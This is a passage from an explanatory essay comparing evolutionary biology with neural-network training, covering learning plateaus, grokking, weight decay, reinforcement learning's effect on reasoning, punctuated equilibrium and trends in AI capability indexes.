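When the researchers nudged every attention head towards the right inputs, the plateaus disappeared and the model learned almost at once. With products of eight inputs instead of three, a model without the nudge made almost no progress in 10,000 steps, while one with it learned the task in under 1,000. The hard part was finding the right inputs, since multiplying them was easy once the model attended to them.

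Products of about half the inputs were the hardest to learn, and products of all the inputs were easy. This is partly because there are 560 ways to choose three inputs from 16 and 12,870 ways to choose eight, but only one way to choose all 16. An untrained head also spreads its attention roughly evenly, which is already close to the right pattern when every input matters. With 32 inputs, the models learned almost none of the tasks in 10,000 steps except products of one input or of all 32.

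Longer texts made the search harder even when the pattern was simple. In another task, the model had to predict each cell in a row from three neighbouring cells in the previous row. The plateau lengthened as the rows grew, and with 512 cells per row the model made no progress in 10,000 steps. With the nudge, the plateau lasted about 100 steps regardless of row length.

Adding attention heads sped up learning in both tasks, probably because each head searches for a pattern separately. A larger population can find rare combinations sooner for a similar reason. But in the task with rows of cells, learning slowed when the researchers divided a fixed total width among too many heads, because each head became too small to hold the information it needed.

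Training on other data first can also help. Baherwani and colleagues trained models with 160 million weights on artificial sequences before ordinary text. Across four seeds, these models learned to repeat a phrase from earlier in the text sooner than models that started from scratch, even counting the extra training, but they showed no consistent gain in continuing a numbered list. Four seeds are too few for a firm conclusion when the timing varies so much. All the language models in the study also had fewer than one billion weights, and the abilities tested were simple.

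### Where the biological account holds

The biological account correctly predicts that an ability can stay out of reach until several parts are present, that the wait can grow very quickly with the number of missing parts, and that useful intermediate steps can remove most of the wait. The limit on learning from correlations applies to both evolution in Valiant's model and gradient descent on squared error, so strict co-requirements are hard for both.

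The account is wrong to require that the missing parts appear together by luck. In a network with small nonzero weights, each part helps the others grow, so they can build up together throughout the plateau. In the product example, two weak parts cause only a short delay, whereas a population can take thousands of times as long to acquire two mutations that are useless alone as to acquire one useful mutation. Timing can still vary widely across seeds, but this variation can come from the starting weights rather than a rare event later in training.

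Restarts can distinguish these two kinds of waiting. If a population needs a rare pair of mutations, and neutral carriers of the first usually die out quickly, the expected wait after a million generations without the pair is still about as long as it was at the start. In the product example with three strengths, a restart after 900 units needs only about 100 more. If a network behaves like the product example, copies restarted late in a plateau should gain the ability sooner than copies restarted early, even though both score close to zero when they restart.

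## Silent change in trained networks

The mutations that prepared Hayden and colleagues' ribozymes for a new target did not make them better at cutting the old one. A neural network can also change for thousands of training steps while its test score stays flat. Whether such a change counts as neutral depends on what is measured.

Test accuracy is the loosest measure, because a network can get closer to a right answer without yet giving it. Training loss is stricter. But many training programs also penalise large weights, so they minimise

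L(θ) + λ‖θ‖²,

where ‖θ‖² is the sum of the squared weights and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Engineers call this penalty weight decay, because it shrinks every weight slightly at each step. A change that leaves the training loss the same but makes the weights smaller still lowers the full objective. Fitness includes everything that selection acts on, so the closest match to a neutral mutation is a change that leaves the full objective the same.

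### How a network moves when its loss is flat

A flat direction is a change to the weights that leaves the training loss the same. Suppose a network's output is w₁w₂ and the target is 1. The weights (1, 1), (2, 0.5) and (10, 0.1) all fit perfectly, as does every other pair on the curve w₁w₂ = 1. In general, fitting n training answers places n conditions on D weights, so if D is larger than n, the perfect solutions usually form a surface with D − n dimensions. A network with a million weights that exactly fits 50,000 numbers would have about 950,000 flat directions.

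*What Happens after SGD Reaches Zero Loss?* (Li, Wang and Arora, 2021) cites several studies that found simple paths connecting separate minima, which are points where no small change lowers the loss. The whole set of solutions may still consist of several disconnected pieces. Each connected piece resembles a genotype network.

Li and colleagues also worked out how noise moves a network along such a surface. The surface is like the floor of a valley, where the loss is zero. Elsewhere in the valley the loss is L = ½h(s)x², where s is the position along the floor, x is the distance up the side, and h(s) is the steepness of the sides. On the floor, x and the gradient are both zero. But noise keeps pushing the network slightly up the sides, where the loss also slopes along the valley, by ½h′(s)x². Gradient descent follows this slope towards places where the sides are less steep.

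The network moves slowly along the valley, by about η² per step, because the average of x² is roughly proportional to the learning rate η and each step multiplies the slope by η again. Moving a substantial distance therefore takes about 1/η² steps, which is 10,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.01 and a million at 0.001.

The kind of noise determines whether this movement is random. If the noise is equally strong in every direction, the network moves randomly along the floor and also drifts in a preferred direction. If the training program adds a small random error to the correct answer at each step, the random part disappears and only the drift remains. In the example with two weights, the total steepness at a perfect solution is w₁² + w₂², which is 4.25 at (2, 0.5) and 2 at (1, 1). A network that starts at (2, 0.5) therefore drifts slowly towards (1, 1), though both fit the data equally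 well. Under squared error, ordinary batch noise disappears once the network fits every example exactly, because each example's gradient is then zero.

Genetic drift has no such preferred direction. It also acts on a population, which can spread across a genotype network. A single training run, by contrast, may move further from one ability as it moves closer to another.

Danovski, Soriano and Lacasa (2024), in *Dynamical stability and chaos in artificial neural network trajectories along training*, tested whether weights followed a random walk in an 83-weight network trained to sort iris flowers into three species. Copies of the network that started almost identical kept moving apart, although their loss curves coincided. Many weights could be removed individually with little effect on the loss, so the copies might have been drifting in directions that barely affected it. A weight that wanders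 at random should travel a long way but end up near its starting value. But the weights that travelled furthest also ended up furthest from where they began, and Danovski and colleagues judged simple neutral drift unlikely. The test provides little evidence about drift caused by batch noise, because they computed every gradient from the whole training set.

### Grokking and the random-walk explanation

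The best-studied silent change in networks is grokking, in which a network first memorises its training examples and only much later learns the rule behind them. Power, Burda and colleagues first reported it in *Grokking* (2022), in networks trained on small sets of examples that followed a mathematical rule. Accuracy on unseen examples sometimes rose from chance to perfect long after the network had fitted the training set. This took more training when the training set was smaller.

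In *Grokking Grokking* (January 2022), Beren Millidge proposed an explanation of grokking that closely matches neutral evolution. He argued that training takes the network to a more or less random point on the surface of solutions that fit the training data perfectly, and that the network then wanders over that surface until it reaches a region that also works on new examples. His *Addendum to Grokking Grokking* (2023) restates the main premise that the true gradient is zero on the surface, so only noise moves the network. *How to explain grokking* (Kozyrev, 2024) also models the process as random motion, using ideas from thermodynamics.

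In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) examined what happens inside a network during the wait before it can handle new examples. They trained a small transformer, the type of network behind current language models, to add two numbers from 0 to 112, with sums starting again from zero at 113, as 9 + 5 makes 2 on a 12-hour clock. The training data contained 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network soon got all of these right, but its accuracy on the other pairs stayed low until about 10,000 passes through the data and then rose to nearly 100%.

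By then the network had learned to add by rotation. It turned the inputs a and b into angles and added the angles. It then gave each possible answer c a score close to a weighted sum of cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113) for five values of k. Every cosine peaks at the correct answer, so the cosines add up there and partly cancel elsewhere.

Because Nanda and colleagues knew the finished mechanism, they could measure its growth at earlier checkpoints. They calculated how well the network did when they kept only the five useful waves in its output. They also removed those waves and measured how much worse the network did on the training examples, which shows how far it had stopped relying on memory.

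| Passes through the data | Normal test loss | Test loss with only the five waves | Training loss without the five waves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,400 | High | High | Falls |
| 1,400 to 9,400 | Flat | Starts to fall | Rises |
| 9,400 to 14,000 | Drops suddenly | Keeps falling | Levels off |

Most of the rotation mechanism formed during the 8,000 passes when normal test loss was flat. Test performance jumped only when the network lost the memorised answers, which had been interfering with the new mechanism on unseen pairs.

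These results are strong evidence against a random walk in this network. Training used all the examples at every step, so there was no batch noise to drive one. The sum of squared weights fell throughout the second and third periods. With less weight decay the network took much longer to generalise, and it did not generalise at all without weight decay or some other penalty on complexity.

However, the hidden measures would not have been much use for forecasting. Nanda and colleagues found them by analysing the finished network and had no way to predict when the jump would come. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, researchers still typically derive such measures from the completed mechanism and then apply them to earlier checkpoints.

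### Weight decay as a hidden form of selection

Later theory explains how weight decay can drive this process. Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking*, proved that training with very weak weight decay has two phases. The network quickly reaches a surface where the loss has no slope. Then, after a time of order 1/λ, where λ is the strength of the weight decay, it starts to move along that surface in the direction that shrinks its weights fastest.

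Musat (2025), in *The Geometry of Grokking*, reached a similar result independently and illustrated it with a model that learns addition from a single example, 1 + 1 = 2. The model's answer is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and its weights start at −1 and 1. Training quickly moves them to about 0 and 2, which gives the right answer for 1 + 1 but the wrong one for most other sums. Any two weights that add up to 2 fit the example equally well. Only weight decay affects the difference between them, d = w₂ − w₁, which shrinks as

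d(t) = 2e^(−2λt).

The table follows the model for λ = 0.01 and omits the very small error that weight decay introduces in the answer to 1 + 1.

| Time since fitting the example | Weights | Answer to 1 + 1 | Sum of squared weights | Answer to 3 + 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 and 2 | 2 | 4 | 10 |
| 35 | 0.5 and 1.5 | 2 | 2.5 | 9 |
| 69 | 0.75 and 1.25 | 2 | 2.13 | 8.5 |
| 115 | 0.9 and 1.1 | 2 | 2.02 | 8.2 |
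| Much later | 1 and 1 | 2 | 2 | 8 |

If a test rounds the answer to the nearest whole number, the model fails 3 + 5 until about time 69 and passes from then on. Halving λ doubles the wait. The model has only two weights and no mechanism that needs several parts, so a long delay followed by a jump is not evidence that several parts had to be in place together.

In *To Grok Grokking*, Xu, Vardi and Safran (2026) gave what they describe as the first complete proof of grokking, the pattern in which a model fits its training data early, does badly on new data for long afterwards and eventually does well. Their proof covers linear regression with weight decay. Weak enough weight decay can make the delay as long as they like, and other settings remove it.

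Grokking in these models is silent in that test accuracy and training loss stay almost flat, but it is not neutral, because weight decay keeps favouring some solutions over others. The citrate synthase mutation in Lenski's bacteria is a better biological parallel than a neutral mutation, because it probably spread by helping the cells feed on acetate.

Weight decay cannot be the whole explanation for grokking. Xu and colleagues cite experiments in which networks trained without it still learned modular arithmetic late, and *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) calculates when this can happen in a simple model, based on the starting weights, the strength of the pattern and the amount of data. The proof by Boursier and colleagues covers only tasks where the network predicts a quantity. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* notes that in classification, where the network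 chooses between categories, the surface of perfect solutions lies infinitely far away. The proof therefore does not cover the network that Nanda and colleagues studied, which was a classifier.

Another explanation resembles crossing a fitness valley. In *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks* (2026), a network is stuck in a poor solution until noise carries it over a barrier. The logarithm of the wait is proportional to the batch size divided by the learning rate. If the barrier makes the wait 1,000 times as long as it would otherwise be, doubling the batch size raises that factor to a million. The evidence comes from simplified networks that the researchers deliberately trapped. Nanda's network had no batch noise, so this mechanism cannot explain its grokking, but it might explain other cases.

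### Restarting a network during the silent period

Lin and Wang (2026), in *Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking*, ran an experiment closer to the citrate replays. They saved the complete state of a network at many points between memorisation and generalisation. They restarted ten copies from each point, briefly changed the weight decay in each by a different amount, and then returned it to normal. They made 239,260 restarts across 70 training runs on three tasks.

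If weight decay sets the pace, as in the addition example, the timing of the jump should depend on the total weight decay applied, because in that example the total determines how far the difference between the weights has shrunk. Raising the weight decay λ by Δλ for a time τ therefore brings the jump forward by τΔλ/λ, and lowering it by the same amount for the same time delays the jump equally. For example, doubling the weight decay for 10 units of time makes the jump come 10 units earlier.

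One network studied by Lin and Wang fitted its training data at pass 375 but reached 95% test accuracy only at pass 9,625. Its response to brief changes in weight decay became consistent only in the later part of that delay. Before about pass 5,000, a change could bring generalisation forward or delay it, with no stable relation to the size of the change. From around pass 5,000 to 5,500, more weight decay reliably led to earlier generalisation and less led to later generalisation. Test accuracy was still at chance, so the network had changed internally thousands of passes before its test accuracy rose.

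The early changes also had a greater effect on where the network ended up. Lin and Wang compared each altered copy with the original at the point where each first reached a given test accuracy, and measured the loss along a straight line between their weights. The line often crossed a region of high test loss for early changes, but this rise in loss nearly vanished for later ones, so later changes mostly affected when the network generalised. Lin and Wang compare this to canalisation, the biologist Conrad Waddington's term for how a developing organism becomes harder to push off course.

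Two details complicate the theory. On the main task, which is to tell whether or not two numbers are both odd or both even, the total size of the weights stayed within about 4% of its starting value throughout the wait. A steady fall in total size therefore doesn't explain why the response became orderly, although weights can be redistributed while their total size stays nearly constant. When Lin and Wang adapted the earlier progress measures to this task, they got little or no advance warning. They also selected runs with a clear plateau and a sharp rise, so the results don't show how common this pattern is.

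### Abilities that wait for the right training

A language model may also have habits that do not yet improve its score on a task but make later training more effective. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) trained two models of about 3 billion weights, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, on Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers with basic arithmetic to reach a target. For example, a player given 25, 30, 3 and 4 can reach 32 with (30 − 25 + 3) × 4.

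Both models began with similarly low scores. After 250 steps of the same reinforcement learning, Qwen solved about 60% of the puzzles and Llama about 30%. Qwen's score began to climb around step 30, as its answers became longer. Before this training, Qwen was already more likely than Llama to check its results, abandon a failing approach, set intermediate goals and work backwards from the target.

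To test whether these habits caused the difference, Gandhi and colleagues trained Llama on a small set of worked examples that contained them before giving it the same reinforcement learning. Llama then matched or exceeded Qwen. It did equally well when all the examples ended in wrong answers, so it had not simply copied correct solutions. Examples of the same length filled with meaningless tokens left it at about 30% to 35%.

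This is good evidence that the habits prepared the model to improve, at least in this game, much as potentiation did in the citrate experiment. But the habits were silent only in the sense that the score didn't reveal them. Anyone reading Qwen's answers could see them. They probably weren't neutral during pretraining either, because a model gets better at predicting text that contains checks and corrections by learning to produce them. Gandhi and colleagues gave Llama the same potential for improvement by continuing its pretraining on mathematical web pages selected and adapted to bring out these habits.

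### Whether reinforcement learning creates abilities

If pretraining prepares abilities in this way, reinforcement learning may only bring them out. Researchers test this by giving the pretrained model many attempts at each problem. A measure called pass@k counts a problem as solved if at least one of k attempts is correct.

*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school-level arithmetic problems that a small Qwen model got wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterwards. The model gave the wrong answers when it always chose the most likely next token. When the same model, still without reinforcement learning, sampled its answers instead, it was right 23.5% of the time on average and solved every problem within 64 attempts. For these problems, reinforcement learning made solutions the model could already produce more likely. The study also found that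 longer training could modestly improve reasoning.

*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) used harder problems, 120 from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, to compare the model Qwen3-4B-Base with a version trained by reinforcement learning. The researchers let the original model write each answer but stepped in at chosen points. The two models' most likely choices differed at about 4% of tokens.

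| How the model produced its answers | Correct per attempt | Share of the trained model's gain |
|---|---|---|
| Original model alone | 10.0% | 0% |
| Original model, starting with the word "Alright" | 13.2% | 35% |
| Same start, with the original model's own top choice wherever the two differed | 14.7% | 51% |
| Trained model's top choice wherever the two differed | 18.4% | 90.5% |
| Trained model alone | 19.3% | 100% |

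One opening word recovered about a third of the gain. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) reports that fixing the first two tokens brought an original model's performance close to that of its trained counterpart, and examines the training data for the source of the effect. An ability that a short prompt can bring out resembles the latent traits in Wagner's account, which need only a new environment to become useful.

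The result with 4% of the tokens is weaker evidence that the ability was already there. The original model generated the other 96%, but the trained model chose the tokens at the points that mattered most, and it had learned those choices through reinforcement learning. Making the original model favour its own most likely answers more strongly did not consistently improve its results on these problems. Allowing many attempts can also exaggerate a model's ability. Answers in this exam are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would solve about 23% of the problems within 256 attempts.

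Other researchers argue that reinforcement learning does create abilities. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) proposes that this training makes a model more reliable at steps it could already sometimes perform, until it can combine them in ways it could not before. Suppose a task takes ten steps and the model gets each one right 30% of the time. It completes the whole task about six times in a million attempts, so 256 attempts would almost never include a success. If training on easier tasks raises each step to 90%, the model completes the task 35% of the time. The ability is new only if a six-in-a-million chance of success doesn't count as already having it.

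Evidence from inside models is mixed on whether training creates new reasoning behaviour or strengthens what was already there. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) tracked patterns of internal activity associated with reasoning. Training strengthened many that were already present, but 13 had no detectable association with reasoning at first and gained one later. The researchers see these 13 as new reasoning behaviour, but the patterns might have served some other purpose earlier.

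The review *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) suggests that both sides may be right about different tasks. Reinforcement learning mainly makes success more reliable on tasks where the original model already succeeds, but it may produce something new on tasks near the limit of what the model can do.

Neither side has shown neutral preparation. If a component improves text prediction during pretraining and later helps solve a puzzle, that is co-option, because gradient descent favoured it for its first use. Neutral preparation requires a component that had no effect on the training objective when it arose. Researchers could distinguish the two by removing the component from a checkpoint saved before reinforcement learning. If the loss on ordinary text rises, the component was already useful. If the loss stays the same, the component may have been neutral,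 though another component might have compensated for its removal.

### An argument from networks to evolution

In *Generalization as the great leap in evolvability* (2026), Steven Frank reasons from AI to biology, starting with double descent, a pattern discovered in large neural networks. As a network gains weights, its error on new data first falls, then rises as the network becomes just large enough to memorise the training data. With still more weights, the error falls again. Frank argues that the same should happen in the networks of genes that control how cells respond to their surroundings.

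A larger network has many more ways to fit the same data. Frank cites theories that learning tends to find the simpler solutions because they occupy larger regions of the space of possible weights. He also cites theories that spare dimensions help a system separate real patterns from noise. He compares connections between genes to weights, past environments to training data, and new environments to the test. He asks which genotypes evolution tends to find among the equally fit ones on a neutral network, and whether those genotypes also work in environments new to the lineage.

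He predicts that yeast, which has more complex gene regulation than most bacteria, should cope better with new kinds of challenge, and that multicellular organisms should do better still. Gene circuits that evolved long ago should also generalise better than recent ones, much as a network may generalise only after long training.

The part of the argument about large regions carries over most easily, since it doesn't need a gradient. Random mutation also finds common RNA shapes more often than rare ones. But a gene circuit that many genotypes can produce may still fail in a new environment. Spare weights are not always enough for generalisation either. Nanda's grokking network had far more weights than it needed to memorise its examples, yet it did not learn the rule without weight decay or a similar penalty. Frank notes that biology tends to penalise complexity less than statistical methods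 do, so evolution might lack the pressure that made that network generalise.

His article presents no new data. Comparing yeast with bacteria would be a weak test because they differ in many ways besides the complexity of their gene regulation, and because complex cells like those of yeast probably arose only once. Multicellular life evolved many times, so biologists could instead compare several multicellular groups with their single-celled relatives.

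### How to test for neutral preparation

Neutral accumulation explains little of the best-understood sudden gains in networks. In modular addition, a penalty on large weights drove the silent change in a particular direction. In Countdown, the preparation consisted of habits that pretraining had probably rewarded. Neutral change may still matter in large language models, whose weights can change in many directions with almost no effect on the loss. But their loss on text usually keeps falling throughout pretraining, which makes it hard to tell neutral change from useful change. For example, Mao and colleagues trained a series of checkpoints on word problems, but the later checkpoints were also better at predicting text.

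A direct test would follow the design of the ribozyme experiment. Researchers could make many copies of one trained network and move each copy's weights at random along flat directions, rejecting any step that changed the training loss or the size of the weights. They would then train the moved copies and a set of unmoved ones on a new task, with the same data and the same range of seeds, and record how long each took to learn it. If neutral change makes new tasks easier to learn, the fastest moved copy should learn sooner than the fastest unmoved one, and different moved copies should learn different tasks quickly. If ordinary training prepares a network only because it moves the weights in a useful direction, random movement of the same length should give no such advantage.

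## Punctuated change in lineages of species and in successive AI models

The fossil record also shows long periods of little change followed by rapid change, over millions of years. In 1972 the palaeontologists Niles Eldredge and Stephen Jay Gould proposed that a species changes little for most of its existence, and that most change in form happens quickly, when one lineage splits into two. They called this pattern punctuated equilibrium. Typically, a small population becomes isolated at the edge of a species' range and evolves into a new species, while the main population changes little. Fossil hunters are unlikely to find the new species until it has spread.

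Punctuated equilibrium does not require a single large mutation. A new species could form through thousands of small changes and still appear abruptly in the fossil record. It also differs from a burst in the number of species, because it concerns how much lineages change when they split, not how often they split, and so could hold in a group that splits once in ten million years. A lineage that never splits may also change quickly when the climate shifts and then change little afterward. This is punctuated change, but not the pattern Eldredge and Gould described.

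Suppose a species with a two-year generation doubles in average weight over 50,000 years. The average rises by about 0.003% per generation, or 0.03 grams for a one-kilogram animal, which is too little for an observer to notice. But 50,000 years is only 1% of the history of a species that lasts five million years. If a site preserves fossils from one moment in every 200,000 years, there is a 75% chance that none date from the transition. In that case, the small form appears in one layer and the large form in the next.

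The fossil record can also hide rapid change that reverses. *The sudden sprints of evolution* (Schraiber, 2018) describes the paradox that biologists who study living populations often see rapid adaptation, while body size in fossils seems stable. If a species grows 10% heavier in one century and loses the weight in the next, a biologist who measures it every century will see rapid evolution, but one who compares fossils a million years apart may see none.

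### Steps in a flask of bacteria

Evolution can proceed in steps even when the environment stays constant. In 1996 Santiago Elena, Vaughn Cooper and Richard Lenski reported an example from one of Lenski's twelve populations of *E. coli*. They measured average cell size about every 100 generations for 3,000 generations. Cell size rose in a few quick steps with flat stretches between them, and they attributed the steps to rare beneficial mutations that spread through the population one after another.

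Selection produces this shape because a mutant is rare for most of its rise. A mutant with a 10% advantage that starts as one cell in five million needs about 180 generations to reach 5% of the population, but only about 85 more to reach 95%. The population's average therefore hardly moves at first, then shifts almost all the way to the mutant's value. Sampling every 500 generations could make several such steps in a row look like a smooth curve.

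These bacteria changed in steps without splitting into new species, so the experiment shows that ordinary selection can cause punctuated change. It does not test whether change is concentrated at the points where species split.

### Bursts where lineages split

To test whether splitting adds to change, researchers compare lineages that have split often with lineages that have split rarely. The living languages of a family have all had the same amount of time to change since their common ancestor, but some have more splits in their past. If gradual change adds 100 units to each lineage and each split adds 5, a language with ten splits will have changed by 150 units and one with four splits by 120. *Darwinian perspectives on the evolution of human languages* reports that languages with more splits have changed more in the Austronesian, Bantu and Indo-European families. *Global-scale phylogenetic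 linguistic inference from lexical resources* describes the version of this test that Mark Pagel, Chris Venditti and Andrew Meade developed for species.

Douglas, Bouckaert and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution is coupled with branching across many granularities of life*, built a more general test. They write the total change along one branch of an evolutionary tree as

d = μrτ + s,

where τ is the branch's duration, μ the average rate of gradual change, r the branch's own speed relative to that average, and s the change that came in bursts at splits. Their program estimates the tree and these quantities together, then compares the result with a model in which s is always zero.

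Some splits are invisible because one of the two lineages died out or nobody sampled it. Douglas and colleagues call these splits stubs, estimate how many each branch contains and assign a burst of change to each stub. A branch with three stubs therefore has four bursts, one at its start and one at each stub.

In simulations, the program never chose the wrong model, but its results were often inconclusive. With sequences of 500 sites, it identified the correct model in 150 of 200 cases and was inconclusive in the rest. With only 20 sites, it identified the correct model in 13 cases and was inconclusive in 187. The researchers then applied it to three large data sets.

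| Data | Average burst at each split | Share of all change that came in bursts |
|---|---|---|
| 142 enzymes that help cells read the genetic code | 9% of the protein's building blocks | 27% |
| 153 physical traits of living and fossil cephalopods (squid, octopuses and their relatives) | 4.5% of traits, or about 7 | 99% |
| 4,990 sets of related words in 161 Indo-European languages | 0.12% of word sets | 24% |

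The language tree has about 510 tiny bursts, one for each of its roughly 320 branches and 190 stubs. Together they add about 0.6 changes per word set across the whole tree. Gradual change adds about 1.7, so bursts account for roughly a quarter of the total.

The cephalopod result is the most striking but also the least secure. By the model's estimate, fewer than two of the 153 traits would have changed gradually in 500 million years. But it also assigned a large burst to the lineage of the living nautilus, which looks the same as its fossil ancestor near the base of the tree. Douglas and colleagues call this a false positive and trace it to the many stubs the model placed on that lineage. They add that traits that depend on each other, such as the presence of a shell and its shape, may change together, which would also look like a burst.

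The study also tested only one alternative, gradual change. If a lineage changed quickly while it was not splitting, the model could fit this by adding stubs. The results are therefore stronger evidence that evolution is uneven than that the unevenness occurs at splits. The test also doesn't show whether the split or the rapid change came first, since rapid change can cause a split as well as follow one.

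Evolution in bursts is not universal. Douglas and colleagues first screened 11 sets of DNA and RNA sequences. Five favoured bursts, three favoured purely gradual change and three were inconclusive. Someone quoted in Royal Society Te Apārangi's *Octopus, squid study yields new evidence on evolution* said the paper "removes all doubt", which is hard to reconcile with the three inconclusive results. In Quanta Magazine's *The Sudden Surges That Forge Evolutionary Trees* (2025), the palaeontologist Gene Hunt said researchers could apply the method to hundreds more fossil datasets. In the same article, Pagel welcomed the evidence for bursts but attributed them to very rapid adaptation, not to a process separate from natural selection.

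Researchers have since looked for punctuated change in tumours, viruses and technology. In *The many ways toward punctuated evolution* (2024), Duran-Nebreda, Vidiella and colleagues, including Eldredge, warn against using the idea as a mere metaphor. To apply it to AI, researchers would need to find both the bursts and the long periods with almost no change.

### A jump or a steeper slope

The research group Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. On this scale Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. Since September 2024 the highest score has risen by about 14 points a year.

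Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 in November 2026, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. The previous record was 169, and a 5-point gain takes about four months at the trend rate. Fable 5.2 was about five months ahead of the trend line, which does not reach 174 until April 2027.

One model this far ahead is weak evidence of a break. Epoch AI's forecast gave the next record model a 90% chance of scoring between about 164.5 and 174, and Fable 5.2 landed at the upper edge. If each record model has a 5% chance of scoring above its forecast range, there is about a 50% chance that at least one in a series of 13 will do so. Bogaart and colleagues call the score "just one data point".

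A single high score is also not enough to tell whether progress has jumped once or sped up. After a jump, scores stay above the old trend by a constant amount, whereas after an acceleration the gap keeps growing.

| Time since the change | Lead after a one-off jump of 5 points | Lead if the slope doubles to 28 points a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 0 |
| 4 months | 5 | 4.7 |
| 8 months | 5 | 9.3 |
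| 12 months | 5 | 14 |

After four months the two look almost the same. After a year, later models should make the difference clear.

The arrival of reasoning models in 2024 seems to have brought both a jump in capabilities and faster progress afterward. Developers train these models, largely by reinforcement learning, to work through a problem at length before answering. For *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to the earlier data from four measures of AI progress and checked how well each curve predicted the later data. On three of the four measures, the best predictor was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for other models. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as steeply.

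Epoch AI's later trend figures allow a rough comparison of the initial jump and the steeper slope that followed. When OpenAI released the first reasoning models in September 2024, the trend line for reasoning models was 4.7 points above the line for other models, which is about nine months of progress at the older pace of 6 points a year. By November 2026, the gap between the reasoning line and an extension of the older line was about 21.5 points. The initial jump accounts for less than a quarter of that gap, and the steeper slope accounts for the rest.

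The date and cause of this break are less certain than the two lines suggest. Epoch AI had earlier put the change at April 2024, five months before the first reasoning models, with the pace rising from about 8 to 15 points a year. During the same months, developers were also giving models more computing power to answer each question. On individual records, several smoothly accelerating curves predicted later scores about as well as the pair of lines. The fourth record is a set of unusual machine-learning problems in which models get only five attempts and no outside tools. It showed no acceleration, though it had little data from before reasoning models. The other three focus heavily on mathematics and programming, where reinforcement learning is easier to apply because a computer can check the answers.

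The slope may have changed a second time since then, at least at one company. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Scores on Anthropic's version of the index had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to Bot Mutiny's summary, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

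With models from all developers included, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggested that the difference may arise because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less closely tuned to the tests than other companies' models. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot fully check the conclusion.

METR guessed that AI's own help with research caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. If that share applies to the rise from 1 to 1.9, the pace without that help would have been about 1.2 times the old pace. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Such an acceleration differs from punctuated equilibrium, in which a lineage goes back to changing very little after each burst.

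### New methods as key innovations

The new methods behind AI progress are better candidates for key innovations than the models themselves. The clearest example is the transformer, which researchers at Google introduced in 2017. Earlier language networks processed a text one token after another, while a transformer can process all the tokens of a training text at once. Developers could therefore train much larger networks on much more text. The transformer's central part, attention, had already been added to the older networks, so building a whole network around it resembles co-option.

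An innovation can arise in one event and still have a gradual effect. According to an earlier estimate, better algorithms made training about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Hans Gundlach and colleagues removed important innovations from small models one at a time and found that those they tested accounted for less than a tenfold gain. They attributed most of the gain they could explain to the replacement of older networks by transformers, whose advantage grew with the amount of computation.

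Suppose a new method's advantage grows by a factor of 1.5 with every tenfold increase in computation. Over a millionfold increase, the advantage grows about elevenfold. If developers take several years to scale up that far, the benefit arrives over those years, even though the method took one year to invent. This resembles the macroevolutionary lags in which a trait arises long before changed surroundings make it matter, except that AI developers change the surroundings themselves by adding computation.

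Some innovations matter because they make later ones easier. *Nothing makes sense in deep learning, except in the light of evolution* (Kaznatcheev and Kording, 2022) treats algorithms as a population undergoing cultural evolution. Published algorithms vary, researchers carry features of one year's papers into the next year's, and some features spread while others disappear. Kaznatcheev and Kording are most interested in what they call deconstraints, processes that adjust one part automatically when another part changes.

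Blood vessels are their biological example. Vessels grow toward cells that signal a need for oxygen, so a mutation that enlarges a muscle does not need a second mutation to supply it with blood. Without this adjustment, both mutations could be needed before either was useful.

Software that computes gradients automatically has a similar effect. Researchers who changed a network's layout once had to work out by hand how to train the new version, and an error in either the layout or the training method could ruin the result. Now the software works out the gradients needed for training. Kaznatcheev and Kording also count the automatic choice of settings, such as the learning rate, as a deconstraint. They do not measure how much such tools sped up the field, but their account suggests a reason why AI research might meet fewer fitness valleys over time.

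### Copying, combining and foresight

Successful methods spread between AI developers far faster than most traits spread between species. OpenAI released its first reasoning models on 12 September 2024. By 24 February 2025, Epoch AI's records also listed reasoning models from DeepSeek, Google and Anthropic. After that month, Epoch AI counted every new model in its analysis as a reasoning model, so there was no longer a group without the trait for comparison. The four developers are also not four independent tests of the innovation, because they could learn from one another. Bacteria in nature also pass genes between distant lineages, but the cells in Lenski's flasks could not.

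Copying among developers can turn rare jumps into a steady trend. Suppose each of ten developers makes a 5-point advance about once every three and a half years. A developer working alone would make no progress for years and then gain 5 points. If all ten copy every advance immediately, each gains 5 points about every four months, or roughly 14 points a year. Real copying is slower and less complete, but even partial copying shortens the flat periods.

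Developers can also put several advances into one model. Epoch AI attributes the efficiency of DeepSeek's models to a combination of a form of attention that uses fewer resources, changes to a design that uses only part of the network for each token, and training to predict several tokens at once. The asexual bacteria in Lenski's flasks could not combine useful mutations from different cells.

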